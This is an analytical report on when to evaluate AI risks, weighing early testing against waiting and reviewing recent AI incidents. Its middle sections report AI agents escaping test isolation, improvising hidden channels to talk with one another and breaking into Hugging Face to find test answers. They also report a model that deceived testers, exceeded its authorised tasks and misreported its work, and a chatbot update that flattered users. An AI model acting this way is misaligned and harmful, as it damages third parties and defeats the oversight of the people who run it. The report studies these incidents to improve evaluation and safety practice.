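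Finally, people often expect visible harm to lead to blunt measures. Officials under pressure have to show that they are acting, and a ban takes less time to write than a rule that separates dangerous uses from useful ones. When nobody is in a hurry, the response can be more precise. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how US regulators dealt with nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meat. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. A ban might have brought back botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning that nitrites prevent. In 1978, the Department of Agriculture instead told producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a related substance, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, inspectors could confirm the cancer-causing compounds in hardly any bacon.

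But of all the ways in which delay might remove options, public pressure has the least evidence behind it. The best-known example of a blunt reaction is the decades after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when US utilities ordered no new nuclear plants. Critics of precaution blame public fear, but Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already in trouble. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine more, mostly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

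### The case for waiting

The main argument for waiting is that evaluators can learn from how a model is used. Before release, they have to guess who will use it and for what. A year later they can study real incidents and design remedies that fit them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of AI that could match people at most tasks, concedes that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. Researchers may spend years on safeguards that prove unworkable or unnecessary. The paper therefore leaves some risks for later, reasoning that AI rarely makes large jumps in ability when the resources that go into it grow steadily. It still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe.

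If AI abilities grow steadily, people who wait will usually see a weaker model cause minor trouble before a stronger one causes serious trouble, but if abilities jump, the serious trouble may come first. Kolt and colleagues stress the jumps. Training improves a model's average performance predictably, but particular skills can appear suddenly. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics on which previous models had managed 2%. Steady growth and jumps could both occur, because a smooth average can hide a sudden gain in one skill. Since the danger usually comes from particular skills, waiting for a mild warning is riskier for hacking or weapons design than for the general quality of a chatbot's answers.

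Another argument is that early restrictions also harm people, although those people are hard to identify. If a regulator limits a model because it can find software flaws, engineers who would have used it to repair those flaws lose a tool. Collingridge's dilemma also applies to early rules, because they can become as entrenched as the technologies they govern. A law written for one year's models may still be in force three years later, when a company has built its whole compliance department around it.

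Casper and colleagues quote several people who think regulation should wait for more evidence, though they disagree with most of them. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, which is the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. A group of seventeen researchers argued more moderately that same year that a policy should have strong evidence behind it if it requires a large commitment, which would allow modest, reversible steps on weaker evidence.

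The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to check an estimate against. They would rather make society better able to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, whatever their source. Software makers could repair flaws faster, hospitals could maintain working backups, and companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences. These measures don't require a forecast, and they would still help after a model's weights had spread around the world, when restrictions on the developer no longer work.

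Resilience is a good answer to the problem of published weights, but it is only partly an argument for waiting. A hospital, for example, has to build its backups before an attack. Resilience makes late discovery less harmful if people have already invested in it. A test showing that models are improving quickly at hacking and slowly at biology would help them decide where to invest first.

Waiting makes most sense when the harm is small and reversible. If a model translates recipes badly, users will complain and the developer will fix it, with little harm done. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, suggest timing the response separately for each field. Safety and security measures should depend on what models can do and whether that changes existing risks, whereas governments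 can adjust workforce policy once they see effects on jobs. This division seems sensible, although losing a job is not always reversible for the person who loses it.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face both sets of arguments at once, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. An earlier edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned more starkly that if governments wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm at all. It also described two arrangements that might ease the dilemma. A company or government can decide in advance to begin certain measures when new evidence of a risk appears, which delays the cost of the measures but not the decision. Or a government can require developers to present evidence of safety before they release a model.

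Casper and colleagues go further and argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent people from getting that evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules soon, because they produce information. They propose 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

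The paper also argues that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies publish what suits them and researchers study effects that are easy to measure. A long run without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. The paper compares recent statements about AI with uncomfortably similar ones that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries made decades ago. The comparison shows that people can demand more evidence in bad faith, but not that Newsom or Narayanan is doing so, or that AI is as dangerous as cigarettes.

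The distinction between the two kinds of rule is more persuasive, because testing a model can provide the evidence that sceptics say is missing. Someone who opposes restrictions on AI could consistently support early tests. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring companies to register large systems "practically negligible". That is probably right for a registration form, but an independent risk assessment demands much more of companies. Casper and colleagues accept that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but reply that this would happen only if policymakers found it persuasive.

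### A rule for choosing between testing early and waiting

A simple calculation clarifies the disagreement. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, s the test's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. The late loss is the total loss from the harm and the response to it if people discover the danger only after harm is visible. The early loss is the smaller total if they discover it in time.

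If the developer waits, the expected loss is p × late loss. If it tests, it pays for the test and catches a share s of the dangerous cases, but sometimes responds to a danger that does not exist. Testing early therefore pays when

p × s × (late loss − early loss) > test cost + (1 − p) × f × cost of a needless response.

The left side is the damage the developer can expect to avoid by testing, and the right side is the expected loss from running the test and responding to false alarms. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the chance of danger is 10%, the test's sensitivity is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Suppose also that the late loss is 100, the early loss is 20, a needless response loses 10 and the test itself loses 0.5. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.7 × (100 − 20) = 5.6 and the right side is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.4, so testing is better. If the late loss is only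 25 and the other numbers stay the same, the left side falls to 0.35 and waiting is better. The two choices are equal at a late loss of 40.

| Change to the illustrative numbers | Expected damage avoided | Expected cost of testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 1.4 | Test early |
| Late loss of 25 instead of 100 | 0.35 | 1.4 | Wait |
| Chance of danger of 1% instead of 10% | 0.56 | 1.49 | Wait |
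| Needless response costs 60 instead of 10 | 5.6 | 5.9 | Wait, narrowly |
| Every alarm leads first to a study that costs 2 and settles the matter | 5.6 | 0.82 | Test early |

Of the mechanisms described above, published weights, dependent users and rapid spread raise the late loss, and resilience lowers it. Critics of early action mostly worry about the loss from a needless response, but this matters much less if an alarm only starts a closer study.

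The calculation needs only a rough value for p, the chance of danger, though Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows p. With the first set of numbers, testing is worthwhile whenever p is above about 2.6%, so two people who put it at 5% and 50% should both want the test. For an unprecedented danger, even judging whether p is above that level may be guesswork, and the late loss may be just as uncertain.

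The rule assumes that people act on correct alarms, but governments often fail to act on correct warnings of war. If people acted on only half of the correct alarms, the expected damage avoided would fall from 5.6 to 2.8. The rule also treats the choice between testing early and waiting as one made only once, although a developer can test early and then test again. It also uses averages, so someone who puts ruling out a catastrophe above almost everything else will test more often than the rule recommends.

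### Past warnings about health and the environment

The nearest thing to a historical check is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two large collections of cases. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the first collection, published in 2001, covered when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did or failed to do. One lesson was to avoid "paralysis by analysis" and to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern. The second collection added cases such as lead in petrol and Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning. In its chapters on past health hazards, the agency found that authorities had more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

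These cases support the idea that the late loss can be far larger than the early loss. They support testing less strongly, because in many of them, as with antibiotic resistance, people already had the evidence and did not act on it. Like most studies of disasters, the collection also consists mainly of cases where the warning proved correct, so it can't show how often warnings are correct.

The agency looked for cases where precaution had turned out to be unnecessary. For the first volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples but received no suitable ones. For the second, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case only if a regulator had taken measures and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases qualified: the 1976 US swine flu vaccination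 programme, the labelling of the sweetener saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, and an expected return of a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain, and scientists had not settled the question for another third.

The journal article behind this count, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, concludes that fear of false alarms is no reasonable argument against precaution. The count does not fully support that conclusion. We can't use 4 out of 88 as f in the decision rule, because f is the share of all harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the 88 are only cases that somebody had already called false alarms. Nobody counted the harmless products that regulators looked at and left alone.

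The definition also excludes some harmful mistakes. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Later research found no link, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. The episode does not count as a false alarm because no regulator had restricted the vaccine. An AI company could do similar damage by announcing an alarming test result that later proved wrong, even if no government acted on it.

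Swine flu is the most useful of the four for thinking about early action, because the decision looks fairly reasonable given what people knew. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. Officials believed that no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. President Ford approved $135 million for vaccines. The 1968 pandemic had cost the US about $3.9 billion. If the programme could prevent half of such a loss, it would have paid for itself as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 7%. This calculation leaves out inflation, the expense of giving the injections and the value of lives.

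The epidemic never came, but 40 million people had received the vaccine, and Hansen and Tickner report that the programme caused some deaths. One member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign of an epidemic appeared. Production, the slow part of the response, would have gone ahead, while vaccination, the part that could injure people, would have been delayed. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because they thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. They had some reason to think so, because in 1957 massive outbreaks had begun when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses. A faster way to deliver the vaccine would have made it much safer to wait for the clearer sign.

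## What do recent AI cases show?

AI developers who found a problem before release could still delay, restrict or drop the model, while those who found it after people had been harmed could usually stop the harm but not undo it. How much the inability to undo harm mattered varied widely. OpenAI reversed a bad chatbot update within days, but it couldn't undo a break-in at another company that happened during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. The cases are too few and too different to show that early testing caused the better outcomes.

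### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

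OpenAI had tested the update before release, but not for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

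Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the model scored well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval was a poor check here because it had probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

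OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many of them may have received bad advice in those few days. OpenAI could not take that advice back, but it still had a very good response because it controlled every copy of the model and had kept the old version.

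OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also expects real use to keep revealing subtle problems that its tests miss, which is a fair reason to learn from use when a company can reverse a release this quickly.

Retiring GPT-4o altogether was harder because some users had grown attached to it, even though withdrawing it was technically as easy as before. They protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. The company restored it for paying customers within days and did not withdraw it from ChatGPT again until February 2026. These users were defending the ordinary version of GPT-4o, so we can infer little about the April update from their protest.

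### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an evaluation caused harm. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had reduced the models' safeguards to find out the most they could do. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

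OpenAI wanted to measure what attackers might do with such models, and the evaluation was early for that risk. But OpenAI had not prepared well enough for the more immediate risk of what the models might do during the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes signs of trouble that began more than six weeks before AI agents (models that work through long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet and use a message board that agents had improvised, neither of which OpenAI allowed. In early July, heavy activity by the agents brought down a shared software service. Security staff closed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Within days, the agents had found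 new ways to communicate and reach the internet, and they carried out the break-in between 11 and 13 July.

The repair in early July removed a symptom while the work went on, so it resembles the partial successes that waste time in a creeping crisis. In late May, OpenAI could have stopped the affected training, closed off the shared service or extended its monitoring before anyone outside the company came to harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this episode among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Another test in June would not necessarily have helped, because part of the company already had the information but the people who needed it did not.

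Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for stolen credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which other AI systems check the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not applied such monitoring to these evaluations. The claim may be somewhat generous, because it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

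The choice of test questions also contributed. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 included 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Checking past results for unsolved tasks would have taken an afternoon, although seeing why they mattered would have required some foresight.

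OpenAI deactivated the research model after the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes wider measures. The company paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" but gives no total.

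If the problem had been diagnosed earlier, OpenAI might have paused less of its research, because it would have had time to work out which parts were dangerous before stopping any. The break-in was not the only reason for these measures. OpenAI had also received worrying test results for an unreleased model called Astra, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety.

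In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the pause a positive sign. She argues that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. Axios points out that nothing guarantees they will, since they also face market pressure.

The new monitoring had a partial test on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had meant to keep it offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alert came after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice anything that led to an investigation. Stopping the run still took longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI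 gives staff to dismiss its most serious alerts as false, though this alert may not have been one of those. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models a second time.

### Warnings before release

GPT-6 Astra, the unreleased model behind part of the August pause, is the clearest case of an early finding that led to action. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy in place since December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. At the "Critical" level for hacking, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion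 the night before, after a few days of test results.

Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, added monitoring, and planned tests with government agencies. Ansoff recommended steps like these when a threat is ambiguous.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. A perfect score can mean that a model saw the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

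The company released the model two days later, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly stronger protections. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking functions. None of these choices required OpenAI to take anything away from existing users. But the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Critics of early restrictions worry about such delays and interruptions.

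Early evaluations can also disagree. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in a UK AISI simulation in which models could attack software that other people rely on, although nobody had asked them to. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

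Both tests ran without OpenAI's usual protections, so neither measures what ordinary users would encounter. UK AISI also cautioned that the models' awareness of being in a simulation could have affected some of their behaviour. The two results are compatible, since a model may stay within limits in one setting and break them in another. But someone who saw only OpenAI's test would have been too optimistic.

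In July, models that UK AISI had given unrestricted internet access targeted real websites in 10 of its 122 test runs. According to Eastern Eye, no harm resulted, but UK AISI halted some of its testing and accepted that it should have supervised the models more closely. Evaluators outside the companies face the same danger as OpenAI did, and testing earlier does not remove it.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, by Apexa Rai (2026), reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, Astra, went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

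OpenAI lost a product launch, and potential customers lost any benefits GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought them. But nobody yet relied on it for their business or daily routine, whereas GPT-4o had users who fought to keep it. Mint describes a tradeoff between making Astra more persistent with difficult tasks and stopping it from taking unauthorised actions. Before release, a developer has time to work on such a tradeoff without experimenting on customers.

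Earlier in the year, Anthropic had limited who could use its Claude Mythos Preview model, which testers examined in March and April 2026. As with Astra, a restricted release let the developer widen access later, which is much easier than withdrawing a model from everyone.

OpenAI could not recall the open-weight models it released in August 2025 once it had published their weights. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported in July that the company had postponed the release, about a week before the planned date, to run more safety tests. Its researchers imitated an attacker by training copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Even these copies did not reach "High", the level just below "Critical" in OpenAI's framework, and the company published the weights.

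This test found no reason to stop, so it led to no further restrictions. Such cases receive less attention than alarms, but they help in judging early evaluation because they show the downsides of testing a model that passes. Here, the downsides included a delay of a few weeks. That delay was probably reasonable before an irreversible step, even though the model passed.

### A government framework for testing before release

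The US government has also prepared to test models before they become widely available. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed a framework for measuring whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies can decline to take part.

The executive order that required the framework and set its deadline dates from 2 June, more than a month before OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems. The order therefore was not a reaction to the July break-ins, although news reports covered the framework alongside them. The break-ins could have influenced the framework's details or made companies more willing to participate, but the dates alone are not evidence of either.

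### What records of many incidents add

Individual cases cannot show how often AI causes harm or whether a rule has reduced it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to answer such questions with methods that health agencies use when their case counts are incomplete. The number of reported AI incidents can rise because systems have become more dangerous, more people use them, or journalists are paying more attention.

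Abraham and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends largely on media reports. They adjusted the incident counts for reporting delays, amount of use and, for deepfakes, public interest as measured by Google searches. Then they sorted the months into phases. These run from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to a persistent problem that may or may not be under control. Each phase is meant to suggest a different government response, such as simple monitoring at first and audits later.

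For self-driving cars, the method could be checked against official records, because California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision. The method and the records put a month in the same phase only 15.3% of the time, and chance alone would produce a match 9.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

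Part of this disagreement was unavoidable because the database contained no incidents in 54% of the months, while California recorded at least one collision every month. Even in the remaining months, the two sources agreed only about a third of the time.

This result is a problem for people who would rather wait for evidence from real use, because waiting helps only if they can measure the harm once it occurs. News reports seem to be a poor way to measure it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the data using their knowledge of where and how companies use the technology.

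Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI, have no official record to check against. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted figures had already shifted upwards in March 2022. In principle, the adjusted figures could have given a warning months before the surge. However, the researchers found the shift by looking back over the whole series, so someone analysing the data in spring 2022 might have seen nothing unusual. The date of the shift also moved to as early as September 2021 when they changed their assumptions.

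Abraham and colleagues also examined 22 laws, company policies and other events by comparing the adjusted risk in the three months before and after each one. After TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, the risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations, a large drop. It did not change significantly after the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety, or after the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. They attribute the difference to who can enforce a rule. A platform can remove content from its own service, but laws are hard to enforce against anonymous people who have copied free deepfake software.

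The explanation is plausible and fits the difficulty of withdrawing published weights, but the evidence for it is thin. In 2020, the database recorded well under one deepfake incident per month, so the TikTok comparison probably involves only one or two incidents. Another comparison in the study goes in the opposite direction, with adjusted risk rising by 1.00 standard deviation after a group of early laws and platform bans in January 2020.

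Abraham and colleagues think this rise continues an existing trend, and they present all these comparisons as descriptive. The fall after TikTok's change could also be a coincidence. Even if the change caused the fall, TikTok's rule came earlier than the broad frameworks and was a different kind of measure, so the comparison can't show whether its timing or its enforcement was responsible.

### Why the cases cannot settle the question

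Most of these cases come from OpenAI over about a year and a half, and they became public because the company disclosed them or journalists found them newsworthy. Uneventful cases are mostly missing, as they are in studies of disasters, so nobody can work out how often late evaluation leads to serious harm or how often early evaluation causes needless delay.

OpenAI also wrote many of the accounts itself, and it has an interest in presenting its pauses as responsible and its new safeguards as effective. It asked METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, to analyse the Hugging Face break-in independently, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the warning signs in late May. Outsiders therefore know less about the weeks when OpenAI could have prevented the harm than about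 the days when it was happening.

The cases also lack a comparison. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra without extra protections or gone ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra. Attackers might have caused great damage, or ordinary safeguards might have been enough. The types of harm differ too. Flattery is easier to reverse than a break-in, no matter when a developer discovers it, so we can learn little about the effect of timing by comparing the GPT-4o update with the Hugging Face incident.

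The effect of an evaluation's timing is also hard to separate from the developer's willingness to act. OpenAI responded within a day to the warning about Astra in August, but it had overlooked signs of trouble in May. By August it had been through a public break-in, and it might have paid less attention to the same test result three months earlier. Astra's early evaluation may therefore have worked partly because another evaluation had gone badly wrong.

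The table compares the five cases for which the sequence of events is clearest.

| Case | Relevant evaluation | When harm became visible | Responses used | Unavailable or costly by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No test for sycophancy before release; some testers had doubts | Within about three days of the start of release | New instructions, then a return to the previous version | Taking back advice already given; later, retiring GPT-4o against users' wishes |
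| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | The harm arose during a hacking evaluation; staff had seen warning signs in late May | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI's role became public on 21 July | Deactivating the research model, pausing training and other work, more monitoring | Preventing the break-in; OpenAI reported great cost and delays to research |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Before release: first warning on 7 August, firmer finding on 1 September | OpenAI reported no harm from it before release | Pausing some work, stronger safeguards, limited access to hacking functions | Main responses still available; delays and interruptions to legitimate work |
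| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Before the planned October release | No public release | Shelving the model | Main responses still available; loss of a product launch |
| Open-weight models, 2025 | Before release, including copies trained to be dangerous | The tests found no reason to withhold the models | Postponing the release for more tests, then publishing the weights | A few weeks' delay; recall became impossible after publication |

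## What would an early, inexpensive evaluation involve?

An early, inexpensive evaluation could consist of a few hundred short tasks or conversations that software scores automatically. Evaluators first decide what they will do if a new model scores worse than its predecessor, then run the test on both. With tools released since late 2025, a small team can build and run such a test in a few days. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

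### The procedure

Evaluators start by writing down a path to harm, the chain of events by which a model's behaviour could lead to someone being hurt. For example, a hospital patient becomes convinced that his doctor is poisoning him and tells a chatbot. The chatbot agrees and suggests further evidence, the patient becomes more certain, and he pulls out his drip. The evaluators then look for the earliest event on this path that they can measure. Here it is the chatbot's agreement, which they can observe without involving a real patient.

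The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar exercise for risks that depend on a skill. Experts identify the bottlenecks that stop most people from causing severe harm today, such as a lack of laboratory skills, and evaluators test whether the model removes one of them. The experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, so a model that can't devise a new biological threat might still help someone cause harm in a way nobody tested.

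Next, the evaluators choose short proxy tasks, which are harmless or simplified stand-ins for the dangerous behaviour. For the chatbot, a proxy could be a five-message conversation in which another model plays the patient. A proxy should take minutes and be easy for software to score. Existing models should sometimes pass it and sometimes fail, because a task that every model passes cannot show differences between them. If the dangerous task is long, evaluators can divide it into steps and give partial credit, which may reveal progress before any model completes the whole task.

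UK AISI recommends that test messages resemble those of the user in the harm scenario being tested. If that user is a beginner, the messages should sound like a beginner's, and evaluators can take them from recorded conversations. UK AISI also found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Ten tasks in each of five areas are therefore probably more useful than fifty tasks in one area.

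Evaluators can try out the tasks long before the new model is finished, because the previous model, smaller models and checkpoints already exist. Running the tasks on the previous model shows whether they work and gives a baseline, which is much harder to reconstruct later. An early checkpoint may be unable to hold a conversation, but developers can still measure its perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If perplexity on biology papers falls much faster than it did for the previous model, the new model may be learning biology unusually well. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun building dashboards that show such measures during training, though this was not yet established practice in 2025.

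The evaluators also spend perhaps a day on elicitation, trying different wordings and basic tools. If they can, they use a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a refusal can look like inability in the scores. UK AISI keeps its practice tasks separate from the tasks it scores, because instructions tuned to the test questions would make the model seem more capable than it is. Both models need the same effort, or the comparison will partly measure how hard the testers tried. For the chatbot, elicitation means looking for situations where it gives way, such as when the patient insists or says he is a nurse.

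A score means little until evaluators compare it with a baseline. If a new model consistently scores below one that the developer already considers safe, the Frontier Model Forum treats this as a reason not to test further. UK AISI also compares models with people, choosing experts or beginners according to the risk. A surprisingly low score needs checking, because the test may be broken.

Someone should then read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the software marked as harmless. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduces a tool for automated testing, shows why. Researchers placed models in fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files to see whether the models would report it to outsiders. Models sometimes tried to do so even when the "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The transcripts suggest that the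 models were partly reacting to a familiar kind of story, which someone who saw only the number of reports might mistake for ethical judgement.

Finally, the evaluators apply a rule they wrote before seeing the results. For the chatbot, the rule might be that a fuller study begins if the failure rate rises by five percentage points, or if a single transcript shows the chatbot encouraging someone to stop medical treatment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers set such levels in advance, and may prefer levels that select too many models for further testing, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. The Forum also warns that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so committing to every detail beforehand can be a mistake. Evaluators could allow changes but record each one, with the reason, before looking at more results.

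### Three tiers of testing

UK AISI's scheme for moving from quick tests to fuller ones has three tiers.

| Tier | Methods | Time needed | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days of testing; one to two weeks including quality checks and the report | To find possible concerns quickly |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | When light tests suggest a relevant gain over the best earlier models |
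| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks | After a large jump in capability or a worrying result in the standard tier |

The scheme dates from before 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. The institute described the tiers as a pilot and an ideal it had not fully reached, and acknowledged that light tests have low accuracy.

In the light tier, checking and reporting the results can take longer than running the tests, so faster software shortens only part of the work. A developer that wants a decision within a week has to plan who will check the scores and who will read the report.

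Automated tests have since become routine in at least some places. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, to examine whether the model behaves as its developer intends. UK AISI used an early version of Petri in its own testing of Sonnet 4.5. The Frontier Model Forum describes another way to start small. Developers run part of a large benchmark, or standard set of test questions, and complete it only if the first results are close to a worrying level.

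### What a full trial with people takes

A biology trial from 2025 shows how much more work the top tier can involve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

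From June to August 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and the most notable gap was in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or reduced success.

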